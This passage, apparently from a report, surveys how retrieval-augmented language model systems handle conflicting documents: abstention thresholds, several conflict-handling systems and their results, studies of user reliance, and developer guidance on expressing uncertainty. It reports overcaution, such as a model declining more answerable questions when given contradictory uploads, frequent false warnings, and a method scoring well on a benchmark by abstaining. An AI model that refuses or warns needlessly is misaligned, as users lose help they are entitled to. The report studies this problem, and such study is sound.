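The system can also use the probabilities to decide when to abstain. Pham Van and Tran score a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability *q* of being right then has an expected score of 2*q* − 1, so the system should answer only if *q* is above 50%.

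For medical or tax questions, a wrong answer may do far more harm than a right one does good. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold for answering rises to 90%. In the example with the 90% prior, the model's memory has a 69% chance of being right, which is high enough to answer under the first scoring rule but not under this one. With the 50% prior, the chance is 95%, which is high enough under both.

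#### Why the size of a disagreement is not enough

Some systems adjust, case by case, how much weight they give the documents in the model's context. One of them, AdaCAD, compares the model's next-word predictions with and without the documents, and gives the documents more weight when the predictions differ more. But the difference only measures how much the documents disagree with what the model learned in training, and it would be the same whichever was right.

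Pham Van and Tran tested this with GRACE, a set of factual questions that each come with several versions of the same database extract. The extract can contain the right answer, a wrong one, both or neither. When Llama-3.1-8B was given extracts with only a wrong answer, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 if the model could answer correctly without the extract and 0.367 if it couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

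On 267 of these cases in which the model knew the answer, it answered wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it, mostly because it abstained more without AdaCAD. When the extracts were right, AdaCAD had the best score of any method.

#### The system and its results

Their own system works in four steps:

1. The model writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the context. It does this six times, and the system counts how often each note appears.
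2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful.
3. The model reads the context and the notes, then states separately what the context supports, what it knows itself and how the two relate.
4. A classifier estimates the probability of each possible answer and adjusts it for the prior, which the user sets. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above 50%, and abstains otherwise.

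The score in the table is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It does not measure whether an answer discloses the conflict, although the third step produces the material for doing so.

| Test | Model | New system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Qwen3.5-35B | 45.3 | 29.4 (vote among several answers) |
| GRACE | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.0 | 27.5 (ordinary reading of the context) |
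| ClashEval | Llama-3.1-8B | −29.1 | −9.5 (GenRead, which answers from memory) |
| Housing law | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.0 | 11.4 (ordinary reading of the context) |

Most of the gain on GRACE came from cases where the context was not fully correct. When the extracts were wrong, the Qwen system scored 17.9, compared with −63.9 for ordinary reading.

The advantage disappears when the context is almost always right, because following it is already the best policy. The system also doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On the housing-law questions, the model was wrong 60% of the time without documents, so its notes made the answers worse. Setting the prior to 99% brought the score back up to 8.8.

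The new system had another weakness on ClashEval, where its probabilities were much too high. It gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time. It still beat most of the other methods. The researchers had altered 89% of the documents, so GenRead did well by ignoring them and abstaining on 62% of questions.

These results also depend on choosing a suitable prior. Pham Van and Tran knew how many contexts in GRACE were right and could set the prior to match. A developer would have to estimate the prior, for example by checking a sample of past conflicts by hand, and estimate it again whenever the documents changed.

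### Three systems that respond to conflicts

Three systems from 2026 detect conflicts among documents and respond to them differently. ConflictRAG, from May, chooses its response by the type of conflict. A small classifier compares the documents in pairs and sends the doubtful pairs to GPT-4o-mini. If the documents disagree about a fact, the system ranks them by qualities such as authority and recency and relies on the highest-ranked. If a figure has changed over time, it prefers the newest and mentions the change. If the documents differ in opinion, it presents each view with its source.

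When the documents contradict the model's memory, however, ConflictRAG always follows the documents. Pham Van and Tran criticise this kind of fixed rule.

EvidentialRAG, from July, chooses between answering, disclosing and abstaining by calculating an uncertainty score. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, have a small language model score how strongly each passage supports each possible answer. Suppose one passage gets 8 points for 400 IU and another gets 8 points for 600 IU, with none for the other figure. The calculation is:

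1. Divide each passage's points by its total points plus the number of possible answers. This gives a belief of 8/10, or 0.8, and leaves 0.2 as uncertainty.
2. Multiply the two uncertainties, which gives 0.04.
3. Multiply the two conflicting beliefs, which gives a conflict of 0.64.
4. Add 60% of the conflict to the uncertainty: 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 ≈ 0.42.

The system answers directly if the result is below 0.35, discloses the conflict if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is 0.65 or higher. In this example, it would disclose the conflict. If both passages supported 600 IU, the result would be 0.04 and the system would answer directly. If neither passage were relevant, the result would be 1 and the system would abstain.

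The system adds further passages one at a time, and the formula's result depends on their order. With a third passage that also gives 8 points to 600 IU, the uncertainty falls to 0.22, and the system recommends 600 IU without the special instructions to disclose a conflict. If it instead first combines the two passages that favor 600 IU and then adds the 400 IU passage, the uncertainty is 0.47 and it discloses the conflict.

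The third system leaves the decision to a person. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a November 2026 system that checks documents when someone uploads them. If GPT-4o-mini finds that a new passage contradicts an existing one, the system holds the new passage back and shows the user both texts. The user can keep either, keep both or write a replacement. The system also checks for conflicts when someone asks a question, and adds a warning to the answer if it finds one.

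The table compares each system with a baseline. For ConflictRAG, the baseline for correct answers is a single prompt that tells GPT-4o-mini to find and resolve conflicts. EvidentialRAG is compared with Corrective RAG, which checks whether the retrieved pages are good enough to use. The third system is compared with the same system without the check at upload.

| System | Measure | What it reflects | Baseline | With the system |
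|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictRAG | Correct answers | Correctness | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| ConflictRAG | Transparency, from 1 to 5 | Disclosure | Below 2.5 for all baselines | 4.35 |
| EvidentialRAG | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Correctness | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| EvidentialRAG | Conflicts explained without taking a side | Disclosure | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| EvidentialRAG | Abstentions | Caution | 25.1% | 39.2% |
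| Human review | Correct answers | Correctness | 61.0% | 63.5% |
| Human review | Answers that repeat an altered fact | Correctness | 3.5% | 0.5% |

**ConflictRAG** shows that a correctness score can be a poor measure of whether a system discloses conflicts. When Wang and colleagues removed the notes about conflicts, the share of correct answers fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, but the transparency score fell from 4.35 to 1.42. A developer who looked only at correctness might remove the notes as unnecessary.

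GPT-4o scored these answers, and their format may have raised the scores. Removing the notes from finished answers lowered the correctness scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points. After allowing for this, Wang and colleagues estimate that the system beat the best baseline on three datasets by 3.1 to 3.7 points, down from 5.3 to 6.1.

EvidentialRAG's "conflict resolution rate" actually measures disclosure, because a response counts only if it summarises the competing claims and does not commit to one without support. Nearly half of EvidentialRAG's responses to conflicts failed this test.

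Hossain and colleagues also scored refusals, counting hedged answers as well as abstentions. EvidentialRAG was right to refuse or hedge in 72.5% of the cases where it did so (precision), and it refused or hedged in 68.3% of the cases where it should have (recall). For Corrective RAG, the figures were 55.3% and 48.2%. The paper reports an F1 of 71.5% for EvidentialRAG's refusals, but the precision and recall it reports give 70.3%.

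More abstention did not always mean fewer errors. When Hossain and colleagues raised the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80, abstentions fell from 39.2% to 28.4%, answers with unsupported claims from 34.8% to 32.1%, and disclosure from 51.2% to 48.4%.

The human-review system kept most contradictory material from reaching the model. For questions about altered facts, an altered passage reached the model 85% of the time without review and 18% with it. The effect on the answers was smaller than that drop might suggest, because the model rarely repeated the altered facts even without review. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. With a different way of ranking the passages, it rose by 5.5 points, just short of significance.

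This test used a simulated user that always recognised a true conflict and kept the original passage, so the results are an upper limit on what human reviewers could achieve. In a real archive, the newer document will often be the right one, and a reviewer would have to work that out and might get it wrong.

The check also misses some contradictions, so reviewers never see them. Zahweh and colleagues estimate that it would catch 59.5% of real contradictions from Wikipedia. It would miss the rest because some pairs never reach the model that judges them, and the model fails to recognize others as contradictions.

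### Too few refusals and too many

Training a model to reason may make it less likely to abstain from answering. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with no known answer, missing information, false premises or outdated facts. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. Larger models were not much better at abstaining than smaller ones.

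A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but the researchers concluded that it did not fix the models' underlying difficulty reasoning about uncertainty. Most of these questions are unanswerable for reasons other than a contradiction, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how often a current reasoning model would answer despite conflicting evidence.

A model can also refuse or warn too often, as GPT-4o did when told to look for conflicting instructions. With one ranking method in Zahweh and colleagues' test, contradictory uploads raised the share of questions the model declined from 32.0% to 42.5%, although the right answer was still in the collection.

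Like other detectors, warning systems can produce mostly false alarms when conflicts are rare. Zahweh and colleagues' system warned the user in 80.6% of cases where the retrieved passages conflicted and in 14.5% of cases where they did not. If 5% of questions involved a conflict, only about 23% of the warnings would be correct. Users who kept finding no conflict might start to ignore the warnings.

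A benchmark with few safe answers can hide this failure because it rewards a system for refusing. GenRead, for example, succeeded on ClashEval but scored 53.9 points lower than Pham Van and Tran's system on the unaltered documents.

Testing a cautious system on questions without conflicts can show whether it abstains too often. Hossain and colleagues used MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. EvidentialRAG abstained on 5.2% of them, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG and 2.1% for ordinary RAG. Its exact-match score was 53.8%, close to Corrective RAG's 54.5%, so its caution about conflicting evidence did not prevent it from answering most ordinary questions.

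### How people react to visible inconsistencies

Disclosure helps only if people use it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions using a language model's responses. The researchers varied whether the responses included explanations and sources, and whether the explanations were inconsistent.

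Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation that hides a conflict can therefore remove a clue that would have made the reader suspicious.

In *One vs. Many*, Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one or more passages that a language model had written in response to a question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought less of the AI's abilities but understood the information better. Understanding improved most for people who read two passages rather than three.

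This result supports presenting both sides of a conflict and suggests that adding more versions may not help. But companies have a reason to hesitate, because showing the inconsistency made the product seem less capable. Neither study covered patients reading about their own medicines or clients reading about their own taxes, who have more to lose and may be less willing to act on an unsettled answer.

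### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and "is uncertain about".

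Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model acting for a user can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but must not treat its prediction of what the user would choose as a choice the user has already made. The passage is about people's wishes and uses an angry email as its example, but the same principle would count against a tax program that silently picks one of two filing statuses for a client.

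The previous version, from OpenAI (2025), has more detailed guidance on uncertainty. Its rule of thumb is to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", with more caution when a mistake could cause serious harm. By that standard, a model should disclose the two allergy entries, because they affect whether the patient takes the drug. It could leave out an outdated vitamin D figure that would not affect what the user does.

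The 2025 version also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

How sure a model must be before it answers depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before, which this ranking doesn't include. Pham Van and Tran's scoring rule needs those values to set its threshold.

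Under the 2025 guidance, an AI system should decide whether to ask the user a question by weighing how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of asking. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the system should answer for the city in New York and note that there are other Rochesters. If someone sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, it should ask for the drug's name, because a guess could be dangerous.

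These guidelines were defaults that a developer could override. If a company told the model to return only a number, the model could not express uncertainty, as in the tax study. According to the 2025 version, OpenAI's models did not yet fully follow it. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests that measure how closely the models follow it.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model, Claude. In the text published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to base that confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with an official body's position. Claude could therefore disagree with the body that issued a disputed medical guideline, provided its confidence matched the evidence. Anthropic's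 *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to the constitution.
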